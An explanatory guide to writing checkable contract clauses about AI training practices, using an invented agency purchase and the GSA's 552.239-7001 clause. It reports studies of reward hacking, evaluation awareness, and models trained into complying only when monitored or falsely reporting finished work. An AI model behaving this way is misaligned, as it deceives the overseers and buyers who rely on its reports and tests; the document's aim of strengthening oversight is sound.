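# Writing verifiable clauses about model training practices into AI contracts

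## Why a buyer would ask how a model was trained

A training clause is a contract term about how a developer trained an AI model. Most terms in a software contract instead cover how the product must behave, such as staying available, responding within a set time and protecting customer data. A buyer of an advanced model may also want training clauses because some researchers argue that certain training choices make a model more likely to misbehave in ways its users will not notice. The vendor is the company that signs the contract with the buyer, and the developer is the company that trained the model. They are often the same company, but a vendor that builds its product on a model licensed from another company may know little more about the training than the buyer does.

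### From predicting text to graded tasks

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next piece of text better. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The teaching slides in UT Austin's *How models are made* also separate pretraining from a later stage that uses RL to shape behaviour.

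In RL, the developer gives the model a task, which it usually attempts many times. Each attempt is called an episode. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores each episode, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task, its tools and its scoring rule together are called an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI labs for Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, describe a typical environment, which has a software project with a bug, tools for editing and running the code, and a grader that runs the project's tests to check that they pass. The algorithm relies on differences between attempts, so a task that the model always fails is no use for training. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

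The word "environment" needs care in a contract, because developers do not all count environments the same way. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone and desktop software and was trained on about 16,300 tasks over 3,348 environments. A clause giving a buyer the records for "every environment" would cover 3,348 items by that paper's count and about 16,300 by the definition in the previous paragraph.

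In outcome-based RL, the grader scores only the final result of an episode, such as whether a bug is fixed, while step-by-step scoring gives credit along the way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this kind of training has grown partly because a computer can automatically check the answer in many reasoning tasks. But every route to the same result earns the same score. If a model searches a software project's later history, finds the repair that a human programmer eventually made, and copies it, the tests pass and the model gets full marks.

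Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against it as the most important quality in an environment. "High reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked," one of them said. Making an environment robust takes many rounds of revision, although Barber and Denain say models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year.

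Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers and outside testers read it for clues to why a model did something. People disagree about whether a grader should ever score it. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that training against the chain of thought may leave a model better at avoiding detection. Developers may also add honesty training, which aims to make a model report truthfully what it believes and has done.

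### Why good behaviour may not settle the question

A buyer can find most defects by using the product and noticing what goes wrong. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, is harder to find this way because the model appears to comply.

Training scores cannot rule it out either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compares a model that does what its developer intends with one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, the two models produce identical outputs and earn identical scores. Their behavior diverges when the grader is flawed, absent, or no longer able to affect any outcome the model pursues. An agent working in a customer's office often operates under one of these conditions.

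A buyer could try to recreate the awkward situations in a test, but the model may recognise the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, and guessing gives 0.5. A model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on one trap task in 34% of attempts, but in 7% once the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice calls the result very tentative. Models can also behave worse in tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que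 sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six OpenAI models heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, apparently in part because some guessed wrongly what the test was measuring. A test score may therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documents in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

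If a model's conduct fits both a good explanation and a bad one, facts about how the developer trained it are evidence about which is right. Unlike a model's behavior, the log of a finished training run can't change in response to being examined. A developer could falsify or lose the log, but contract law has long dealt with false statements and missing records.

### How far the evidence goes

Experiments only partly support the argument that particular training choices can lead to scheming, so training clauses do not rest on settled science.

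Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Training Natural Schemers*. They used 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example episodes to give the openly available model Kimi K2.6 four traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, a willingness to act on probabilities instead of worst cases, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the documents or episodes demonstrated acting differently when unwatched. The researchers then ran RL in three environments where a company rule got in the way of helping the user. In one, a sales agent had to push the expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. The reward scored task quality and compliance with the rule. Every scored episode was monitored, and the model could discover this from a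 file.

The measure was the rate of compliance when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored. During RL, this gap rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in the sales environment, from 0.01 to 0.61 in a coding environment, and from 0.18 to 0.43 in an environment about withholding answers on sensitive topics. "Always comply" and "comply when watched" earned the same score, so nothing in the training favoured always complying, even though the reward had no error in it.

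A warranty to the buyer that "no grader rewarded deception" would have been true of this model, but it would not have covered two other facts that mattered, the traits the model had before RL and the monitoring of every scored episode. The traits seem to have been necessary. After the same RL, a control model without them developed no such split in two of the three environments. In the third it showed some, but this came from following the rule, not from reasoning about who was watching.

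This evidence is limited. The three environments are variations on one conflict, the researchers picked prompt framings that brought out the behaviour, and the RL lasted only 20 steps. The effect did not carry over to an independent self-preservation benchmark. It reproduced fully on one other model and partly on another, but did not reproduce on the Nemotron models.

Evidence from a commercial developer's own training run supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Højmark and colleagues took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of RL that came before any safety training, and gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behavior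 had come to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, which could contribute to scheming but is not the same thing. Over the same part of o3's training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions also rose or stayed about the same.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. In its published assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model talks about being tested much more than earlier models did, but that the effects on behaviour are only modest. A buyer who asks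 for training clauses is therefore protecting against a risk of unknown size. That may well be worthwhile for an agent with wide access to a public body's systems, but it is harder to justify for a tool that drafts meeting notes.

### Warranties, covenants and efforts

A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true, with a remedy if it is not. For example, "No grader in the final RL phase scored the model's chain of thought" would be a warranty about past training. If any grader did, the vendor is in breach, even if the vendor was careful.

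A covenant is a promise to do or not do something in the future, such as "The vendor will not replace the model with one whose graders scored the chain of thought." Covenants are important in AI contracts because the model the buyer inspects before signing is rarely the one it is using when the contract ends.

An efforts standard, such as "reasonable efforts", requires a vendor to try but not to succeed. A vendor that promises reasonable efforts to prevent reward hacking can keep that promise and still deliver a model that learned to cheat. Vendors have a good reason to prefer this wording, since nobody can guarantee that RL produces no reward hacking. But it makes a breach harder for the buyer to prove. A buyer can prove a warranty false with one contrary fact, but to prove a lack of effort it has to show what the developer knew, what it could have done and what it did instead, which takes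 far more of the developer's internal records.

A contract can specify a result ("the agent will not report a task as complete when it is not") or a process ("the developer trained the agent in such and such a way"). Specifying the result is usually better when the buyer can check it, because the vendor stays free to choose its method and bears the risk that the method fails. Specifying the process makes sense when nobody can inspect the result properly. Buyers of pressure vessels specify the welding procedure and the welder's qualifications as well as the vessel's strength, because testing every weld to failure would destroy the vessel. Scheming seems to be a similar case, but welders have long experience of which procedures give sound welds, and AI developers have nothing comparable for scheming. A buyer that specifies only the process takes on the risk that the vendor follows it exactly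 and the model misbehaves anyway.

### An invented purchase

The worked examples all use the same invented purchase, with invented numbers. A public agency pays $30 million over three years for an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model's last RL phase consisted of 10 million episodes spread evenly over 2,000 environments, or 5,000 in each. The agency expects two successor models during the term, so only one of the three models it expects to use exists when the parties sign the contract.

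The number of environments is of the same order of magnitude as in published research. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a set of 1,000, a third the size of *MintAct*'s. A leading developer may well use many more.

The agency can mostly see only the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to publish. The developer has the training records: the logs, code, grader prompts, data lists and saved model versions from the run.

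| What the agency wants to know | What the agency can see | What the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the graders reward? | A general description, if the developer published one | The code or prompts of all 2,000 graders |
| Did any grader score the chain of thought? | A public statement, if there is one | The inputs that each grader received |
| Did the model find ways to cheat? | Examples the developer chose to disclose | Logs and scores of the 10 million episodes, as far as it kept them |
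| How did the model change during RL? | Nothing but the end product | Saved versions from earlier points in the run |
| How does it behave now? | Its outputs, the agency's own tests and its own usage logs | Internal tests, monitoring of its own staff's use, and the model's internals |

Published documents vary in detail but tend to describe the training run as a whole. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that RL for MAI-Thinking-1 used chains of thought with task-specific feedback, human preference signals and safety signals, and that the company trained three specialist models, one of them for helpfulness and safety. A buyer can learn from this that safety counted toward the reward, but would need access to a particular grader to learn how it scored safety.

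Outside experts can often check little more than the buyer can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who share non-public material usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms few outsiders see. It calls for auditors to have access to training processes, model internals, governance records and staff interviews. The o3 experiment shows why such access matters, because it compared early and late versions from the same run, and a customer with only the final model could not have repeated it.

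A developer can hold the training records without knowing everything in them. Reading all 10 million episodes at two minutes each would take one person about 333,000 hours, or some 170 years of full-time work, so the developer too depends on samples and automated searches. A faulty grader in a single environment would affect only 0.05% of the episodes, and the developer might not know about it.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep the records closed. Barber and Denain found that some build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and a list of 2,000 environments would tell a competitor a good deal about those priorities. The agency also has limited bargaining power. An Observer op-ed on AI procurement says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 88% of companies' use of large language models, and describes suppliers that set their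 terms and change their products without negotiating.

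## Turning a training aim into an obligation that can be checked

Suppose the agency in the example purchase gets its vendor to accept one sentence about training, "The vendor trains its model to be honest." If the vendor's AI agent later reports work it did not do, that sentence will be little help to the agency, because the vendor can point to whatever honesty training took place. The agency cannot show that the vendor promised more, and it has no right to see evidence that would settle the matter.

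The sentence states an aim, but an enforceable clause has to describe something a company does, in enough detail that an outsider could later find out whether the company did it.

### Six questions

Someone who took no part in the negotiation should be able to answer six questions from the text of a training clause:

1. What act does it require or forbid?
2. Which training does it cover?
3. What record would show whether the act took place?
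4. Who looks at that record?
5. What result counts as failure?
6. What exceptions apply?

Words such as "honest", "safe" and "aligned" describe the model a developer hopes to end up with. To get there, the developer writes graders, adds environments, removes documents from the training data and stops runs that go wrong. A rough test of whether a clause names an act is whether two engineers who watched the training would agree that it happened. They would agree on whether a grader received the chain of thought, but they could easily disagree about whether the developer "encouraged" honesty.

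The clause also has to specify which training it covers, because a statement can be true of one stage and false of another. The agency's model had a last RL phase with 2,000 environments, but it also had pretraining and perhaps earlier RL. Any graders that were models had their own training too. In the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, a clause limited to the RL would have missed traits the model already had. Writing "all training" is a poor solution because few vendors know enough to promise anything about all of it. Those that agree will probably add "to the vendor's knowledge", which changes the promise into one about what the vendor knew.

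The records used to check a clause must show what the developer did. If the clause concerns what graders received, the useful records are the code that assembled their inputs and some of those inputs. An internal policy against showing graders the chain of thought is evidence only of what the developer intended. Ten million episodes take up a lot of storage, and a developer may have deleted most of them, so for a finished model the buyer should ask before signing which records survive.

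The person who reads the record might be the buyer, an officer of the vendor who signs a certificate, or an assessor. The choice of reader limits what the rest of the clause can sensibly promise. If the buyer will see only a summary, a promise that can be checked only in the code is of little use.

The clause should also state how much deviation it allows. If a vendor warrants that "no grader" breaks the rule, a single violation among 2,000 graders puts it in breach. A careful vendor will therefore ask for some tolerance, and the parties should write it as a number, because a word like "material" leaves the threshold to a judge.

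Exceptions need the same care, since developers sometimes have good reasons to do what a clause forbids. They may deliberately train a deceptive model to study it, or use a bargaining game in which bluffing is part of the task. The drafter can list such cases. If the drafter instead softens the whole clause with "generally" or "where appropriate", it will be unclear which cases the parties had in mind.

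### Four forms a clause can take

A ban forbids an act, such as "No grader in the final RL phase received the chain of thought." Bans work best on acts that leave a clear trace, because the buyer can then prove a breach with a single example. Proving compliance is much harder, since someone has to check all 2,000 graders or check a sample and accept some doubt. Bans also suit practices the buyer would reject in any amount. If a small amount is harmless, a ban mostly produces technical breaches, and the vendor will raise its price to cover them.

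With a duty, the vendor promises that the developer will do something, such as "run at least 100 environments in which the task is impossible and the model earns credit for saying so." Compliance is easy to prove because the vendor has every reason to produce the evidence. But the developer can comply badly. A hundred careless environments would be 5% of the agency's 2,000 and might teach the model nothing. Duties therefore suit a buyer that can specify a minimum quantity and check a few examples for quality.

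A disclosure clause requires the vendor to describe its training but not to change it, so it should be easier to obtain than a clause that requires a particular practice. It suits a buyer that does not know which practice is better. That probably describes most buyers, given the present evidence about scheming. The vendor breaches the clause by making a false statement or omitting a required one. A vendor can satisfy a loosely worded clause with generalities, so the drafter should specify the facts wanted, such as what input each class of grader received. The buyer also needs a right to act on unfavorable disclosures, for example by declining a new model.

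The remaining form is a measured threshold, such as "In a random sample of 500 high-scoring episodes, no more than five earned the score by reward hacking." Thresholds suit problems that no developer can eliminate. They need a fixed sample size and sampling method, and a named judge for borderline cases. The risk is that a developer that knows which detector will count the hacks can train until that detector stops firing, much as training against the chain of thought may leave a model better at avoiding detection.

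### A real clause: GSAR 552.239-7001

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, has a new standard clause that mentions training, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. According to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), GSA circulated drafts in January and March 2026, then formally requested comments on a third on June 17. It issued the final text on September 28, effective October 19. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that GSA issued the clause through a class deviation, which lets it use the clause immediately and hold the formal rulemaking later.

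Most of the clause concerns the data that the government puts into a large language model (LLM) and gets out of it, so it would be unfair to judge it all as a training clause. But GSA rewrote the part on training between March and June and again before the final version, so the drafts show how a training aim can change under public comment.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system "is developed and monitored" in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first was truthfulness, including acknowledging uncertainty. The second was political neutrality, under which the contractor "must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the system's outputs.

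"Developed" could cover anything from pretraining to the last adjustment before release. But the ban depends on intent, so a faulty grader that accidentally rewarded partisan answers would not breach it, however partisan the model became.

The June draft came closest to describing acts. Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' alerts, reports that the draft expressly prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), documents the system looks up while answering, or other configuration methods. An outsider with access could at least look in those places. The list doesn't mention reinforcement learning (RL), though, and people disagree about whether it counts as "fine-tuning". A developer can push a model towards partisan answers without changing its data, by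 using a grader that scores them higher. A clause that bans specific methods has to cover the reward, or it may miss the most direct one.

Naming the route still left "bias" without an agreed test. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other groups in asking GSA to remove the "unbiased AI principles", arguing that they were ill-defined. Two engineers could agree that a set of news articles went into the training data but disagree about whether it introduced bias.

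The final text replaces all this with one sentence. The contractor must "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual and analytical prompts. As FedScoop quotes it, the sentence continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory."

The March draft required the AI system to acknowledge uncertainty. The final sentence puts this duty on the contractor, presumably because of an editing mistake. It is hard to say what this requires, since contractors do not answer prompts. The sentence also repeats "must", so a lawyer could argue that the duty to acknowledge uncertainty is absolute while the rest requires only reasonable efforts.

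The sentence also covers only "user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". That includes a manager asking the agency's agent whether it ran the tests. But if the agent finishes a job and volunteers "all tests passed" when it ran none, the contractor can argue that the sentence does not apply because nobody asked.

Under the March draft, the government could request "existing commercial documentation or disclosures sufficient to demonstrate compliance". The contractor need not write anything new, because the documentation must be "existing", but what it hands over must be "sufficient" to prove compliance. If no existing document does that, it is unclear from the text whether the contractor is in breach. The draft lists examples, including published model descriptions, testing methods and "any other information necessary" to evaluate the system, but all of them are examples of existing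 commercial documentation. The prompts for 2,000 graders exist but would not count as commercial documentation.

The March draft does not require contractors to disclose model training methods, although ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) says it does. The closest item on the draft's list is the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", which concerns how the system works in use. An agency that relied on ExecutiveGov's description would have wrongly expected the draft to entitle it to see a grader.

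In June GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exception protected contractors, whose secrets can leak from a buyer's files. In a training clause, though, a blanket exception removes almost everything useful from the record, because developers most want to keep their graders and environments from competitors. An exception can instead limit who sees the record, so that an assessor reads it and the buyer receives only the conclusion.

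FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* points out that under the final text, contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", although GSA deleted the list of those principles from the clause. An executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles, so the order may define the term. A private contract would have no such order to rely on.

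The government also gets a record of what the model did on government tasks. The March draft required a system that uses reasoning or agentic steps to summarise those steps and make the summary available, including through an audit trail. The final text keeps this requirement, which, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, covers the steps the system records but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The summaries are useful for catching a false report, but they don't show which reports earned high scores in training.

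**Government testing.** The right to test is the strongest of these terms. In March GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments of the system as deployed for government users, "at any time using its own benchmarks", and required contractors to supply the tools. The government did not have to reveal its test questions or methods. This keeps contractors from training on the test, but it also means they cannot know what score would satisfy the government. The final text keeps the right and lets the government test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what unsolicited ideological content meant.

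These tests measure the model's behaviour, while the final training sentence concerns the contractor's efforts. A model can fail even if the contractor tried hard, and a contractor that made little effort can license one that passes. So the government has a good way to tell when a model is inaccurate but almost no way to tell whether the contractor broke its promise about training.

GSA may have decided that it does not need to know how a developer trained its model. Under the June draft, the government could suspend use of a model until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed performance issues, while under the final text it can suspend use "at any time". A buyer with that right can stop using a bad model without proving anything about its training. This only partly protects a buyer worried about scheming, because the buyer has to notice a problem before it can react.

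| Question | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What act? | Commercial efforts towards truthfulness and neutrality; no intentional encoding of partisan judgments | No introducing of partisan or ideological bias; a truthful, neutral model | Reasonable efforts to design, train and configure for accuracy |
| Which training? | "Developed", with no stage named | Training data and fine-tuning; RL not named | "Train", with no stage named |
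| What record? | Existing commercial documentation | Documentation, except trade secrets | Documentation and testing methods on request |
| Who looks? | The government | The government | The government |
| What counts as failure? | No pass mark | No pass mark | No pass mark |
| What exceptions? | None specific to training | Trade secrets; LLM features incidental to the purchase | LLM features incidental to the purchase; contractors' internal systems |

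Only "who looks" has a clear answer in all three versions, and the government can look only at paperwork and test results. The June draft gives the fullest answers on the act and the training, but it listed places to look for something that nobody could define. GSA dropped most of that detail in the final version, and the comments suggest it had reason to. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually".

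### What "reasonable efforts" commits a vendor to

The argument for an efforts standard is strong when the promise concerns a result. According to Mondaq's summary, the June draft required contractors to "ensure" that the LLM was truthful, with no mention of efforts. Read literally, that requirement would put every contractor in breach the first time its model invented a citation, so vendors would sign it only if they expected nobody to enforce it.

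GSA's wording also shows how imprecise effort standards can be. The March draft used "commercial efforts" for the principles and "reasonable effort" for giving agencies access to successor models, without defining either term. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" on training but "best efforts" when contractors check their subcontractors, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Drafters commonly treat "best efforts" as more demanding, but courts have not done so consistently. If it is more demanding here, a contractor must try harder to check its subcontractors than to make its model accurate.

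The standard is hard to enforce. Suppose the agency tests its agent and finds that 8% of its factual answers are wrong. That error rate does not show how much effort the developer made. The agency would have to learn that, say, a group of graders gave full marks to confident wrong answers, that the developer knew, and that a fix was affordable. Then it would have to show that a reasonable developer would have made the fix, which means comparing the vendor with other developers whose training the agency cannot see either.

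Self-reporting does not fill the gap. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the final clause requires a contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours of having actual knowledge of it. A contractor will seldom know that its own efforts were unreasonable in the way it can know that it has lost a file.

A buyer can accept the phrase "reasonable efforts" and still get something it can check by attaching minimum steps. For example, the parties could agree that reasonable efforts to keep graders from rewarding false reports require at least that, before release, the developer's staff read 50 high-scoring episodes from each of 100 randomly chosen environments and record every false report they find and what they did about it. At two minutes an episode, the reading would take about 167 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, it would cost $25,000, less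 than 0.1% of the $30 million price, so the vendor would struggle to call it unreasonable.

The promise then has two layers. The vendor must take the listed steps, and a file shows whether it did. It must also use "reasonable efforts" on anything the parties failed to foresee. The drafter should write that those efforts "include at least" the listed steps, since a vendor could otherwise argue that the list is the whole duty. A flat promise suits the steps because the developer controls them completely, while the softer standard suits the honesty of the resulting model, which the developer does not fully control.

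### Rewriting the sentence

The agency's original sentence, "The vendor trains its model to be honest," can now go through the six questions.

Honesty is too broad for one clause, so the agency picks the kind of dishonesty that would hurt it most, which is an agent reporting work that it did not do. It first drafts a duty: "The developer scored an episode lower if the model falsely reported completed work." The vendor reasonably objects that in much outcome-based RL, the grader runs tests and never reads the model's closing message, so a false message and a true one earn the same score. The duty would put most of those environments in breach. A ban is more realistic: "No grader scored a false report of completed work higher than a truthful one." Graders that ignore the message comply, and the ban catches graders that a model could persuade to give credit for work it did not do.

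The agency then specifies which training the clause covers by adding "in the final RL phase of the model named in Schedule 1". It would like to include earlier phases, but the vendor cannot say which graders from those phases still exist, and the agency prefers a narrow promise that it can check.

Old logs record the score each episode earned, but not the score it would have earned with a different closing message. With working copies of the graders, someone can take a finished episode, write a truthful closing message and a false one, submit both and compare the scores. So the clause requires the vendor to ensure that the developer keeps the graders in working order, along with sample episodes to run through them.

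The agency has nobody qualified to read the record, and the vendor will not give the agency's staff access to the graders, so an assessor approved by both sides reads the record.

Defining failure takes the most thought. Graders that are themselves models give slightly different scores each time, so a false message will sometimes outscore a true one by chance. The parties therefore have each message scored five times, compare the averages, and ignore gaps smaller than a tenth of the maximum score. They agree to sample 200 of the 2,000 environments and allow at most four bad graders in the sample. If 20 of the 2,000 graders are bad, the vendor will fail this check about 4% of the time. If 100 are bad, it will pass about 2% of the time. Between 20 and 100, the result depends more on which environments are sampled, and the parties could narrow that range by using a larger sample.

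For exceptions, the vendor mentions a few negotiation games in which the model is supposed to bluff. The agency accepts up to 20 such environments, each one listed. The result reads:

> The vendor warrants that, in the final RL phase of the model named in Schedule 1, graders did not score false reports of completed work higher than truthful ones. The vendor will ensure that the developer keeps working copies of all graders from that phase, with sample episodes, until one year after this contract ends. Within 60 days of signature, an assessor approved by both parties will choose 200 environments at random, submit a truthful and a false closing message to each grader five times, and compare the average scores. The vendor is in breach if the false message scores higher by more than one tenth of the maximum score in more than four of the 200 environments. Regardless of the test results, the vendor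 is also in breach if it or the developer knew of such a grader at signature and did not tell the buyer. This clause excludes up to 20 environments, listed in Schedule 2, whose tasks call for deception.

The provision on knowledge is needed because the threshold tolerates some bad graders. Without it, a vendor that knew of four could sign without disclosing them. A breach of this provision will be harder to prove than a breach of the threshold, since the evidence would be in the developer's bug reports and messages, but having to sign it gives the vendor a reason to ask the developer about bad graders first.

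The vendor can also check whether the main promise is true before signing. Checking all 2,000 environments takes 20,000 scorings, which a computer can do unattended once someone has prepared the messages. Vendors should be more willing to give a flat warranty when they can easily test it first.

The agency gave up breadth to get this precision. A model could satisfy every line and still lie about matters other than completed work, or learn to lie from an earlier part of its training. The clause also covers only the model in Schedule 1. The agency expects two successors, whose graders may not exist yet, so for them the same wording has to become a covenant, with a new schedule and a new sample for each model.

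## Which model and which company the clause binds

The developer has already trained the first model by the time the agency signs, so the vendor can warrant facts about that training. That warranty does not cover the two expected successors, so the contract needs a different clause for them. If each of the three models is used for a year, $20 million of the $30 million will pay for the successors.

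### Past training and future training

Suppose the agency wants a ban on graders that read the chain of thought. For the first model it would write:

> The vendor warrants that no grader in the RL training of Model 1 received the chain of thought.

The obvious version for the successors is a covenant:

> The vendor will ensure that no grader in the RL training of any successor model receives the chain of thought.

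The vendor can check the warranty before signing, but to accept the covenant it must predict how fast-changing training methods will develop over three years. The covenant also gives one customer a say in a model that the developer trains for all its customers. Another buyer might want the opposite, such as a grader that penalises unreadable reasoning, and the developer could not satisfy both. The agency might also regret the ban by year three, because the evidence on scheming is unsettled.

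A covenant about supply is easier to agree:

> The vendor will not supply a successor model under this contract unless it first warrants that no grader in that model's RL training received the chain of thought.

The developer can train as it likes, and the agency gets a new warranty about each model once that model's training is over. Lawyers who draft company acquisitions do something similar when they have the seller repeat its warranties on the day the sale closes. But if the developer changes its training practice, the vendor has no successor model it may supply. The agency must then stay on the old model, which is available only while the developer keeps running it.

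The supply covenant also covers any training of the successor that took place before the agency signed. A promise about what graders "will" receive does not cover graders that ran before then, and neither does a warranty about Model 1. The drafter can tie the promise to the model by adding the words "whenever that training took place".

### Identifying the model

A product name does not identify a model well enough, because a developer can alter the weights and keep the name. A better identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. The developer calculates the hash of the weights and the parties write it into Schedule 1. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the agency cannot recalculate the hash, but an assessor with access to the weights can. The schedule should also include the hash of any compressed copy the developer runs,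 since compression changes the hash even without new training.

One product may use several models and send easy requests to a smaller one. GSA's March draft required AI systems to report "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", which would let an agency see what model handled a request. A training clause should list every model that may answer, because a warranty about the main model does not cover the others.

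### What escapes a clause on the final phase

Limiting the clause on false reports to the final RL phase was a reasonable compromise for a finished model, but it's riskier for successor models because the developer decides where each phase begins. Suppose the developer trains the second model on 200 environments with graders that read the chain of thought, then starts a "final" phase with another 1,800 without them. A warranty limited to the final phase would be true, even though a tenth of all the environments broke the rule. The developer may have split the run for engineering reasons, without intending to evade the clause.

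Other parts of a model's history can escape in the same way:

| Part of the history | What can happen there | Why a warranty on the final RL phase misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (the result of pretraining) | Documents in the training data give the model traits that later affect how it responds to RL | No grader is involved |
| Earlier RL phases | A faulty grader teaches the model to claim work it did not do | The grader had stopped running before the final phase |
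| Data generated by other models | The model imitates an older model that had learned to cheat | The faulty grader scored the older model |
| Updates after delivery | The developer runs more RL to fix a complaint | The training happened after the warranty |

Data from other models is probably the hardest of these to draft for. A developer could have an older model attempt a million tasks, use a grader that reads the chains of thought to pick the best 100,000 attempts, and train the new model to imitate them. The grader would shape the new model's reasoning much as RL would, but it would never score an episode in the new model's RL, so even a warranty that rules out such grading in "all RL phases" would be true.

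The contract can define "training history" as every process that set or changed the model's weights, including training on other models' output. The vendor then lists those processes in a schedule and warrants that the list is complete. This commits the vendor to much less than a warranty that every stage was free of bad graders, and it is easy to enforce because one unlisted training run proves a breach. The agency can keep its strict warranties for the final RL phase, where records survive, and require only disclosure for the other stages.

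The definition needs a stopping point, because the older model has its own training history, as do any graders that are models. It can reasonably stop at naming those models in the schedule. The agency can then ask about any model that worries it, perhaps because the developer has published reports of that model cheating.

Some models make part of this unnecessary. GSA's final text defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose training code and datasets, among other things, are publicly available, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A buyer could inspect much of that model's training history, although the definition does not name graders or environments. An "Open-Weight Model" has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. A buyer can hash the weights itself but would still know almost nothing about how the developer produced them.

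### When the vendor did not train the model

Suppose the agency's vendor is a reseller that licenses the model and builds the agent around it. A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it, and the developer has not signed this one. The vendor can still warrant how the developer trained the model, and the agency can claim against the vendor if the warranty is false. But the developer owes the agency no records. The previous section's clause also has the vendor "ensure that the developer keeps working copies of all graders". If the developer deletes them, the vendor is in breach even though it had no power to prevent the deletion.

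There are two common ways to bring in a company further up the supply chain. With a flow-down, the vendor must put the same duties into its contract with the developer, or with a cloud company that must in turn pass them on to the developer. The agency still has no direct claim on the developer unless the contracts give it one. The other way is a short separate agreement between the developer and the agency. Building owners often get one from a subcontractor that designed an important part of the building, so that they can claim against it directly. For a training clause the direct agreement is better, because the agency mostly needs access to records that only the developer has. A small reseller may be unable to obtain either arrangement.

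GSA tried three answers to this problem in seven months. The March draft made the contractor responsible for compliance by any "Service Provider", which included a company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI system without being a party to the contract. This covered a developer that licensed its model to a reseller. In June GSA divided the supply chain into four roles, including the "LLM Developer", which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as parties that design, train and publish models. Holland & Knight notes that the developer had its own clause, 552.239-7001-1.

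The final text drops the role definitions and those separate clauses. Mondaq reports that contractors must now pass duties down to a subcontractor doing AI design, development, deployment or operation only to the extent that it "collects, processes, stores, retains, trains on, fine-tunes on, or otherwise handles Government Data". A developer that hands its weights to a cloud company and never receives a government prompt therefore seems to fall outside this requirement. Even a developer that runs the model itself, and so handles the data, might argue that "to the extent" limits its duties to the data and excludes how it trained the model.

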